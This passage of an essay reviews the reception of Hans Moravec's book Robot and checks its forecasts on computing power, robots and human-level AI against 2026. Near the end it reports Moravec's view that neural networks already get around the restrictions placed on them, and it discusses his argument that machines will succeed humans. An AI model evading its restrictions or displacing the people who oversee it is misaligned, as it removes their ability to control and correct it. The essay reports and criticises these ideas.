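In SIAM News, Case called the forecast of mass unemployment the best part of the book. He thought that most workers might be unemployable at any wage within forty years. Poor countries would lose the advantage of cheap labor, and factories would move back nearer their customers. He considered Moravec one of very few people to have noticed this, and thought that was reason enough to read the book. He was less sure about the rest. Moravec had remarked that long-range forecasts usually turn out too cautious, and Case suspected that Moravec "has avoided that pitfall with room to spare".

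Case thought one could accept the predicted unemployment without believing in robots that write sonnets. That is true of job losses from unmanned factories, but most people would become unemployable only if robots could also do the jobs that Case himself called too sensitive or complex for existing machines. That would require much of the progress that Moravec's timetable predicts.

The poet Christopher Dewdney was more interested in the book's politics. In *We, robots?* (1999), he explained that Moravec expects capitalism to end within a century because companies that pay their owners waste resources and so lose to companies that don't. Dewdney didn't ask who would invest in a company that pays its owners nothing. Moravec's taxes and regulations at first made him worry that the libertarian of *Mind Children* had become an authoritarian, but he decided that the rules were mainly a way to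 get superintelligences off the Earth and into space, where they could compete freely. He also found Moravec humbler than ten years earlier, and willing to admit that his predictions might look as wrong in a century as Jules Verne's do now.

### Software and customers

Holt saw three obstacles to humanlike robots. He thought the shortage of computing power might be temporary, and he worried more about software. Even a trivial everyday inference can depend on background knowledge from anywhere in human culture, and the number of facts that might matter grows explosively. Because of this difficulty, known as the frame problem, programmers have to confine a program to a small artificial world. Bonnie Holte Bennett objected in AI Magazine that better hardware doesn't by itself produce the necessary software.

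Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, developed the objection in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for the website Edge. He asked whether large programs are unwieldy only because of human error or by nature. He saw no evidence that computers were improving fast enough to overcome the problem without new intellectual achievements. Moravec has a partial answer to Holt, since his later robots learn about the world without programmers having to describe it. This answers Lanier less well, because somebody would still have to write the learning program and the simulator, both large pieces of software.

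Holt's remaining objection was cost, since humans can already do everything a humanlike robot could do and, he joked, unskilled labor can reproduce them cheaply. Moravec had made nearly the same joke, and concluded that the robots would have to wait until their brains cost about $1,000. Rob Kling, who organized a symposium on the new books at Indiana University in March 1999, doubted that anybody would want them even then. As Chapman (1999) reported in *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, Kling argued that companies build robots, and that their industrial customers want machines for narrow tasks. Raj Reddy, the founder of Moravec's institute, agreed. At an October 2000 conference that Scientific American covered in *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), he said he didn't think society would spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities.

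Robert Killheffer, the reviewer for Fantasy & Science Fiction, drew the opposite conclusion from the economics. He found Moravec's machines easier to believe in than Kurzweil's because they develop through intermediate steps, each with a practical use (Killheffer, 1999). On this view, sales of a cleaning robot pay for the next model, so nobody has to decide to spend billions on an artificial human. The disagreement is about whether customers will keep paying for more versatile robots. The limited evidence available in 1999 favored Kling. Dewdney mentions solar-powered robot lawn mowers that sat unsold in warehouses across North America.

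### Who checked the numbers?

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, later complained that McGinn's review had been skeptical about consciousness but had essentially accepted the extraordinary technical claims at face value. The complaint also applies to Casti. Tom Easton, who had read the book in manuscript, was more careful. In *The Reference Library* (1999), he says that nobody could confidently predict or rule out such leaps from the infant state of robotics. He saw an almost religious attachment to belief on both sides, and sided with Moravec. But Moravec had given dates, and a critic can doubt those dates without believing that machines will never think.

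Case described the technical argument in the most detail. He reported a second way that Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, based on memory. The early Macintosh computers all ran at half a MIPS but had different amounts of memory. Users found the machine very fast with an eighth of a megabyte, tolerable with half a megabyte, lethargic with one and slow with four. Moravec inferred that a computer needs about one MIPS for each megabyte. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, they hold 100 million megabytes, so the brain should need 100 million MIPS, the same figure he had calculated from the retina.

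The agreement is less impressive than it looks because those Macintoshes, all of which Apple sold, have ratios of memory to speed that differ by a factor of 32. Applied to the brain, those ratios give anything from 12.5 million to 400 million MIPS, even if one byte per synapse is right. Case repeated the rule without testing it. Sandberg examined the brain estimate more closely in the commentary on Moravec's article.

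### Joy's warning

Killheffer had cheered for Deep Blue and expected to enjoy the book. He agreed in principle that machines might be humanity's heirs, but to his surprise he resisted the idea. He asked why people would choose such a future. He wrote that they might decide not to build the robots, and that Moravec's own book might make them mistrustful.

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was one influential reader of *Robot*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, his April 2000 cover story for Wired, Joy says that his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a conference and received part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication. The book quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. The passage describes people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off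 would amount to suicide. Joy showed it to friends, and then found more material to show them in *Robot*.

He quotes Moravec on what happens when species meet superior competitors. Moravec says that when North and South America joined, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, robots would do the same to humans. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and drive prices so high that people could no longer afford to live. Moravec adds that governments could prevent this by taxing the robots, "perhaps for a long while".

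Joy calls this "a textbook dystopia". He also quotes the part about taxes, which is Moravec's remedy, and he is right that Moravec thinks it temporary. But Joy uses the forecast differently from Moravec, who wanted to explain why humans would need a pension and could stay calm about what came later because he regarded the robots as children. Joy thinks a robot's existence would be so unlike a human one that "the robots would in no sense be our children", even if they began as copies of human minds.

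He offers little argument for this. His best evidence is that he had struggled for decades to make software reliable and had learned that people overestimate their ability to design things. That experience is a good reason to distrust Moravec's plan to build corporate law into the machines and correct the mistakes later, but it has little bearing on whether a robot could be somebody's heir.

Joy expected the hardware by 2030, when he thought computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. If those had about 1,000 MIPS, his machines would have ten times the power Moravec estimated for the human brain. He worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots, because the products of all three, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous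 technologies and limit the search for certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993. He admitted that verification would be harder for technologies with so many commercial uses.

Brown and Duguid, in a reply to Joy, recalled the 1950s, when futurists promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected an apocalypse. The comparison is a fair warning against both Joy and Moravec, though we cannot learn anything specific about robots from a failed forecast about reactors.

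### The Stanford symposium

On April 1, 2000, Hofstadter brought Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec together at Stanford for a public symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The announcement, which Engelbart (2000) forwarded as *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, lists John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, as the other main speaker, along with four panelists. A participant's report in The Integrity Papers, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, puts the audience at 700 to 800.

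Hofstadter invited nobody to the panel who thinks intelligence requires a biological brain, according to *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* (2000), Mike Linksvayer's account of the afternoon for the Extropians, an internet mailing list of technological optimists. The speakers could therefore leave Searle's and McGinn's objections aside. Linksvayer says they argued about how soon humanlike machines would come and whether to give up dangerous technology.

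Holland was highly skeptical of the dates. He compared machine intelligence to fusion power, which had absorbed billions of dollars over five decades without success because the theory wasn't good enough. Kurzweil said that something like Moore's law applied to software too, but when Holland asked why, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming, a method that evolves programs by trial and selection, reported that imitating roughly one second of brain activity had taken him 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Kurzweil pointed out that a skill can be copied freely once a program has learned it, which is true, but researchers also have to run all the attempts that fail.

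Someone asked whether a machine intelligence program from a century later could run on the computers of 2000. Kurzweil and Moravec both seemed to say no, because those computers lacked the speed and storage. Linksvayer accepted the point about storage but didn't see why a lack of speed would do more than make the program run very slowly. McCarthy had made the same point about speed in 1976.

Moravec spent much of his talk, transcribed as *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, on simpler robots. Research robots that used flat maps got lost or stuck about once a day. He estimated that robots with three-dimensional maps would go months between such failures, which was probably reliable enough to sell. He expected that within five years hundreds of thousands of factory vehicles would use such maps and that ordinary workers could train them. He also expected a home vacuum cleaner like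 Dustbot before 2010.

Moravec also answered Joy, saying that anybody can learn to make dynamite, but society has developed defenses against people who misuse it, much as animals evolved immune systems. If somebody released an engineered disease, he said, a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had worked on creating it. He saw essentially no chance of halting the new technologies, because each small improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. American manufacturers, whose slogan was "automate, emigrate, or evaporate", had learned this in the 1980s.

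Joy and Moravec agree that these technologies need no rare materials or large laboratories. Joy concludes that they are dangerous and Moravec that nobody can stop them, and both could be right. The comparison with immune systems is also weaker for robots than for diseases. Moravec concedes that an engineered disease might do considerable damage before the defense succeeded, but he expects the defenders to win because they have more people and knowledge. They would not have that advantage against machines more intelligent than people. Moravec also suggests that people could escape biological threats by becoming nonbiological, but this would not help those who want to stay human.

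Linksvayer recalled Joy putting the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, answered the title's question with a flat no. He expected intelligent machines to fill many specialized niches, as calculators had, without any one of them replacing people. Late in the day Kurzweil read out a fake press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware development. Half an hour later, according to The Integrity Papers, he conceded that completely unrestrained development was probably naive.

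### Kurzweil and Moravec

*Robot* can't have inspired *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Booklist (1998) gives the publication date of Moravec's book as November 1998, and Kurzweil's followed on January 1, 1999. According to the symposium's announcement, the two came out independently. If Moravec influenced Kurzweil's argument, he did so earlier. *Mind Children* had charted the falling price of computation since the start of the twentieth century, and Kurzweil's book has the same kind of chart.

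Kurzweil and Moravec agree closely on when a $1,000 computer will match the brain, although their estimates of the brain's computing power differ widely. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He still arrived at about 2020 because he assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 12 months. Moravec's date, in the 2020s, fits a doubling time of 18 months.

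At Stanford, Moravec explained why his estimate was lower than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil wanted to reverse-engineer the brain and perhaps simulate its neurons, and simulating neurons takes more computing. Moravec preferred efficient programs that do the work of whole groups of neurons. His figure is useful only if people can write those programs, while Kurzweil's depends on progress in brain scanning. Killheffer doubted that scanning would improve as fast as computers.

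In Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the chapter on the brain's computing capacity repeats Moravec's estimate from the retina, 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. It also gives estimates of about 10<sup>14</sup> based on the brain's hearing system and about 10<sup>15</sup> based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. Kurzweil then adopts a more cautious figure of 10<sup>16</sup>, 100 times Moravec's. If computing power doubles every year, computers would reach the higher figure less than seven years after reaching Moravec's.

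Kurzweil and Moravec disagree mainly about what happens to people. Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines, first through brain implants and then by uploading, until nobody can tell the two apart. Moravec expects machines to succeed humans, though some people could join them by uploading. Casti summed up Kurzweil's version by saying that humans won't exactly disappear, and added, "Isn't that comforting?"

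His irony is partly justified. Kurzweil's book includes conversations with Molly, a woman who uploads her mind. By the last chapter, as Killheffer notes, she has to simulate an old-style human personality to make herself understood. Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* had predicted much the same for uploaded minds. The two men describe similar endings and differ mostly over whether to call Molly a survivor or a descendant. Kurzweil can say that she agreed to every step, which matters a great deal morally but doesn't settle whether anything human is left at the end.

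### The Extropians and Bostrom

Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond human biology, had known Moravec's ideas for years. Greg Burch, a director of the Extropy Institute, reviewed *Robot* for the Extropians mailing list in November 1998. In *Moravec's "Robot"*, he called the book an update of *Mind Children* with more detail about the four generations. He recommended it as a history of AI but had misgivings about the last third, and thought the novelist Greg Egan had made similar speculations more entertaining. Moravec told the Stanford audience that rocks might contain conscious patterns, which Linksvayer called "run of the mill daydreaming for extropians", though pleasant to hear in public.

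The Journal of Evolution and Technology published Moravec's article on computer hardware and the brain in its first volume, in 1998. The article wasn't taken from *Robot*. The journal had received the manuscript in December 1997, almost a year before the book went on sale.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the retina estimate in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a 1998 paper that draws on Moravec's work from before the book. Bostrom took 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second as the low end of what a human-level machine might need. For the high end he counted the signals that pass between neurons, a method Moravec rejected, and got about 10<sup>17</sup>. The thousandfold difference is ten doublings of computing power, or fifteen years at one doubling every 18 months. Bostrom could therefore argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century without settling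 which estimate was right.

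## How the predictions have fared by 2026

Moravec's forecasts about computers have held up better than those about robots. The table gives the book's main dates and one for home computers from the article version of its third chapter.

| Forecast | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| factory vehicles that work in unmapped areas | about 2000 | late: Moravec founded a company to build them in 2003 |
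| small vacuum robots for the home | 2005 | on sale by 2003, but much simpler than he described |
| universal robots | 2010 | not achieved |
| 100 million MIPS in a home computer | before 2030 | about reached in graphics-chip arithmetic, 300 times short in ordinary instructions |
| robots that reason like people | about 2040 | programs reason well, but without the robots |

### What $1,000 buys

Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at $999, can do about 56 trillion ordinary floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) per second. It does about twice as many in the low-precision matrix arithmetic that AI programs mostly use. Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS is 100 trillion instructions per second, so the card roughly reaches it. Counting from the 500 MIPS of 1998, computing power has doubled about every 18 months.

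But Moravec's MIPS measure the speed most programs get, so he took his figures from benchmark suites that exercise a computer's memory as well as its arithmetic. A graphics card approaches its peak only when thousands of small processors do similar arithmetic at once. An ordinary desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles per second, does about 320,000 MIPS. By that measure, speed has doubled only about once every three years since 1998. Reaching the target would take eight more doublings, which almost certainly won't happen before 2030.

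Memory is further behind. By Moravec's rule of one megabyte for each MIPS, a humanlike computer needs 100 million megabytes, while the RTX 5080 has 16,000.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who discussed the article alongside Hanson in 1998, anticipated the change of hardware. He doubted that the cheap machine had to be general-purpose, and guessed that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue without restricting it to chess. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps, citing graphics hardware as an example from outside AI, but thought the advantage might not last. Graphics processors later became the standard hardware for AI, rather than the reprogrammable chips Clemmensen had suggested.

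### Carlsmith's estimate

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain may be wrong. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and reviewed the evidence in a report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations per second are enough, given the right software. That is ten times Moravec's figure, a difference that computers would take about five years to make up at one doubling every 18 months. Carlsmith gives less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second.

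Carlsmith puts little trust in estimates based on the retina. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though this may be far more than the task requires. Scaling up to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure then gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for the brain, and the neural network figures give 10<sup>16</sup>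 to 10<sup>20</sup>.

Carlsmith relies mainly on counting signals between neurons, the method Moravec rejected. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, a slower rate than many earlier estimates assumed, about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross the synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Moravec's figure of 10<sup>14</sup> is within this range, which supports his estimate more than his method.

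Carlsmith also avoids calling any figure the brain's equivalent. He compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough, but no number of bricks is equivalent to the steel bridge. *Brain Efficiency*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that each brain-sized network needs about one graphics processor. On that view, the hardware is already here, but researchers lack the right algorithms.

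### Vacuum cleaners and humanoids

Moravec missed his first robot deadline. In the preface, Moravec (1998) mentions a business plan to let existing factory vehicles work in unmapped areas by about 2000, but he did not found the company, Seegrid, until February 2003. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) describes the planned first product as a cart that a customer would push once through a building, stopping to name the important places. The cart would then drive itself to any of them. By 2003, industry had put about a hundred thousand self-guided vehicles to work over fifty years, and most still followed wires, markers or reflectors.

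Moravec's date for the robot vacuum cleaner was 2005, and iRobot's Roomba seemed to be winning customers by 2003. But the early Roomba mostly wandered about the floor without making a map, while Moravec had imagined a machine that learned its way around the house. In Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave that April, at 77, he says that the latest of his family's several generations of robot vacuums, a Roborock, is the first to do what he was hoping for in the 1980s. Many Roborock models navigate with a small laser scanner. In 2003 such scanners cost $5,000, and Moravec expected the price to fall only slowly, which was one reason he preferred cameras.

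The universal robot hasn't arrived. In 2003 Moravec moved its date from 2010 to perhaps 2020 and doubled his estimate of the computing power it would need, to 10,000 MIPS. He doubled or tripled the figures for the other three generations. The nearest thing in 2026 is the humanoid robot, and the plans for it are modest. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from ChatGPT, reports that Hyundai will begin placing Boston Dynamics' Atlas in its Georgia factory in 2028. The robots will start with repetitive and high-risk work, and Hyundai plans to have them do more complex assembly by 2030. In Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025), Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics, doubts that humanoids in the home are "a thing in the foreseeable future".

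These are plans and opinions. A better test would be Moravec's own, which is whether a robot can go six months between mistakes. A buyer can't judge that from a video of a humanoid folding one shirt.

The delay is awkward for Moravec because slow computers aren't the cause. An ordinary desktop processor now exceeds the 300,000 MIPS he assigned in 2003 to the mouselike second generation of robots, yet there is still no lizardlike robot that can do most simple chores. He can't blame the robots' bodies either, since he also wrote in 2003 that engineers could already build ones adequate for manual work. He had said he would accept defeat if computers matched the whole human brain and robots still lacked some animal skill. Computers haven't clearly reached that point, but it already looks as if either his figures for smaller animals were too low or the programs are much harder to write than he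 allowed.

### The flood takes another route

Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape gradually flooded by rising computing power, and he got the early order right. Computers reached human level first in arithmetic, then in chess. He placed theorem proving in the foothills with chess, and in 1998 he could cite EQP, a program that took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer to prove a conjecture that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years. Computers have since reached human level in theorem proving too.

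Moravec was wrong to place social interaction with locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the last abilities machines would master. Machines learned to hold a conversation long before they could tidy a kitchen. He told his interviewer he was surprised by how suddenly neural networks passed the Turing test. He should have expected language to come sooner, given his explanation of the paradox, because it is a much younger skill than walking or grasping. Social interaction also includes reading faces and sharing a room with people, and machines have made less progress on those.

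Another weakness of the landscape metaphor is that its single water level represents only computing power. Language models also needed text, which the internet held in enormous supply. Nobody had a comparable record of people working with their hands. Hanson had asked in 1998 whether knowledge would arrive as fast as hardware, and for robots it came more slowly.

One attempt to supply the missing experience resembles Moravec's monkeylike generation, which was supposed to rehearse its jobs in a simulated world. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to build factories and robot tasks in simulation first, so that collisions happen there. Shimabukuro explains that engineers then transfer the successful behavior to a physical robot, whose experience improves the simulation. Moravec had expected factory supercomputers to do such work for the early generations, but he thought companies would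 be selling lizardlike robots by then and paying for each improvement out of the sales.

Reasoning arrived before the robot generations that Moravec expected to precede it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, asks where GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, belongs among the lizard, mouse, monkey and human. It fits none of them, because it could write an essay about an overflowing bath but had never acted in the physical world. Moravec expected his fourth generation to get the meaning of its symbols from the simulator introduced in the third. Language models learned enough meaning from text to write programs and solve hard problems, so a large part of human intelligence turned out not to need a robot body.

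Moravec also favored other methods over neural networks, the approach that ended up working. In the 1998 commentary, he said that more specialized ways of organizing control and learning seemed much better for robots. He thought the brain was stuck with masses of slow components, while robots could use fast serial processors. Geoffrey Hinton was developing modern neural networks along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, according to Huxiu, and Moravec didn't take them seriously. He compared them to cargo cults, in which people build a control tower out of bamboo and wait for planes to come.

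### Who would pay for it?

Moravec thought humanlike AI had to wait for cheap machines, since nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. David Villa, a reader writing in the same commentary as Hanson, gave two reasons to do it. It would prove that machine intelligence is possible, which he thought was surely worth as much as testing a theory in particle physics. And if $20 million got close to human intelligence, $30 or $40 million might go beyond it. The resulting machine could then improve itself and eventually produce very cheap, very powerful minds.

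Moravec replied that the cost would be at least hundreds of millions, because a supercomputer also needs people to keep it busy. He didn't think enough people saw the need or believed it would pay off. He said physicists had faced the same problem before the Second World War, when splitting atoms looked like an eccentric hobby, and that only the bomb changed this. He preferred to wait, because spending more increases computing power only in proportion to the money, while the power available for the same money multiplies over time. He hoped that a mass market for utility robots would eventually attract more investment than any government program.

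This was sensible as a description of 1998, but companies did not wait for the $1,000 brain. Carlsmith's report quotes a 2020 estimate that training a leading AI system can take a month and cost $100 million. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. Moravec was right that commercial investment would far exceed government programs, though the money went into software that people use through a screen.

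His reason for waiting overlooked his own point, in the same article, that robots can share what they learn. A computer at the factory, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the one in the robot, does the training, and every customer gets a fully educated copy. If so, a $20 million machine produces a program that can run in a million places rather than one artificial human, and the cost per copy may be quite small. Companies can also keep the program in a data center and let many customers share the hardware, so the price of a brain never has to fall to $1,000.

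### A lifetime of operations

Moravec's target is the computing speed needed to run a finished mind. Modern AI systems must also be trained, which takes far more computation than answering a question. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify one picture but took 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as many.

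The same comparison works for a human life. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so a brain with Moravec's speed does this much by the age of thirty:

10<sup>14</sup> operations per second × 9.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds ≈ 10<sup>23</sup> operations

| Model | Operations for training | Time at Moravec's speed for a brain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 10<sup>19</sup> | 28 hours |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 100 years |
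| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 12,000 years |

GPT-3 therefore used about three times as much computation as a brain performs in thirty years, and Meta's Llama 3.1 used about 400 times as much. With Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup>, GPT-3 used less than the brain, and Llama 3.1 used about 40 times as much as the brain. The units don't match exactly, and a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas a neural network starts with random numbers. Still, the table suggests that Moravec focused on the wrong date. One $1,000 computer of the kind he predicted would need a century to train GPT-3. Ten thousand of them, costing $10 million at his price, could do it in four days if they worked together perfectly.

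Running GPT-3 takes little computation by comparison. The model has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses roughly two operations per parameter to produce each fragment of a word. A computer with 100 million MIPS could in principle write almost 300 fragments per second, much faster than anyone talks.

Moravec knew that trial and error would take a lot of computing. He told Hanson that evolution had needed no more than about 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments, including all the failures, and that engineers had already repeated much of this work. But he didn't estimate how much computing each experiment would take, so his predicted dates didn't account for the computing needed for learning.

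### Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, attacks the whole practice of using the brain to predict when AI will arrive. Most of the essay is a dialogue. It opens in 1988 with an imaginary Moravec, who predicts strong AI for about 2010 because supercomputers will then reach 10 trillion operations per second. Yudkowsky's character answers that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a given level of knowledge requires. Moravec had a graph of only the first, and Yudkowsky argues that it can't give a date without the other two.

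The real Moravec had not predicted AI for 2010. In the comments, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, traced the claim to a sentence in *Mind Children* where Moravec predicted that a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and that a personal computer costing $1,000 would match it by 2030. (Moravec later remembered the price given in the book as $10,000.) Daniel Kokotajlo found the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", meaning 2028, and a passage predicting that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years. Gwern added that the 1998 forecast was about hardware, and that researchers would then need time to use it.

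Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have improved a bad argument between 1988 and 1998, after watching ten years go by. This doesn't answer Christiano and Kokotajlo, who were quoting the 1988 book. The hardware forecast was also better than Yudkowsky gave it credit for. The essay says supercomputers reached 10 trillion operations per second in 2008, but Moravec reported in 2004 that several already had, including one that Virginia Tech had built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

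His main objection holds despite the mistake. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in the same discussion that Moravec's threshold had already passed and there was still no human-level AI. Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on hardware, arguing that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Kosoy asked whether a 1960s-style chatbot could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware.

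Chess offers some evidence for both of them. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a much later program. Modern software would have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing budget, while modern hardware would have cut the budget by a factor of much more than a thousand. Software matters more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old program can hardly use the extra power. Faster computers therefore matter most as long as people keep finding programs that can use them, which Moravec tended to take for granted.

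Yudkowsky's immediate target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which used brain estimates to work out how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her results as a 10 percent chance by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Cotra included the computing needed for training, the largest omission from Moravec's calculation, and got later dates than he did. Rejecting Moravec's method did not commit Yudkowsky to later dates, and he expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

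### Moravec's name in 2026

People now remember Moravec mainly for the paradox, as Huxiu notes, and it describes the robotics of 2026 well, since language models pass exams while robots struggle with housework. One question in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, from a second list written by the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro, is whether this is exactly what the paradox predicts or a violation of it. It is partly both, because the paradox predicted that housework would be hard, but Moravec had concluded that AI would have to master housework before it could reason broadly.

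Writers who cite one of Moravec's books usually cite *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky's essay is about its numbers, and Huxiu's account covers it in several paragraphs but *Robot* in only one sentence, about the Mind Fire. Carlsmith cites Moravec's 1998 work for the brain estimate, and Gwern asks about the four generations and the law-abiding robot companies, but few others seem to use what was new in *Robot*.

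Moravec's succession argument has lasted longer than his timetable. Wright's Gizmodo article *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (2026) starts with his 1987 declaration "This is the end" and presents him as a forerunner of technology executives who think superintelligent machines are inevitable and humans must step aside for them. Gwern calls Moravec vindicated on computing, but the questions about succession are much more critical. One is whether anyone has the right to create a species that will dispose of us, and another is whether it was naive to expect a swift and painless takeover.

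Moravec still thinks AI is roughly on his schedule and that humans will have to make way for it, but he has changed his mind about how much control humans will have before then. In the 1990s he expected engineers to write a robot's motives into its program, and his plan for tame companies depended on this. Neural networks learn their behavior from data, and he told his interviewer that the way they get around restrictions already shows such control won't work very well. His new view removes the part of *Robot*'s argument that was supposed to give humans a long and comfortable retirement.

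It doesn't seem to trouble him much. He recalled a debate in Germany with Joseph Weizenbaum, who had the audience on his side and called the succession genocide. Moravec thought at the time that no species lasts forever. That is true but a poor answer, since no person lasts forever either and murder is still wrong. Moravec no longer wants to upload his own mind, which he thinks sounds uncomfortable and a bit painful. He spends much of the day on his iPad, talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power and starship designs.
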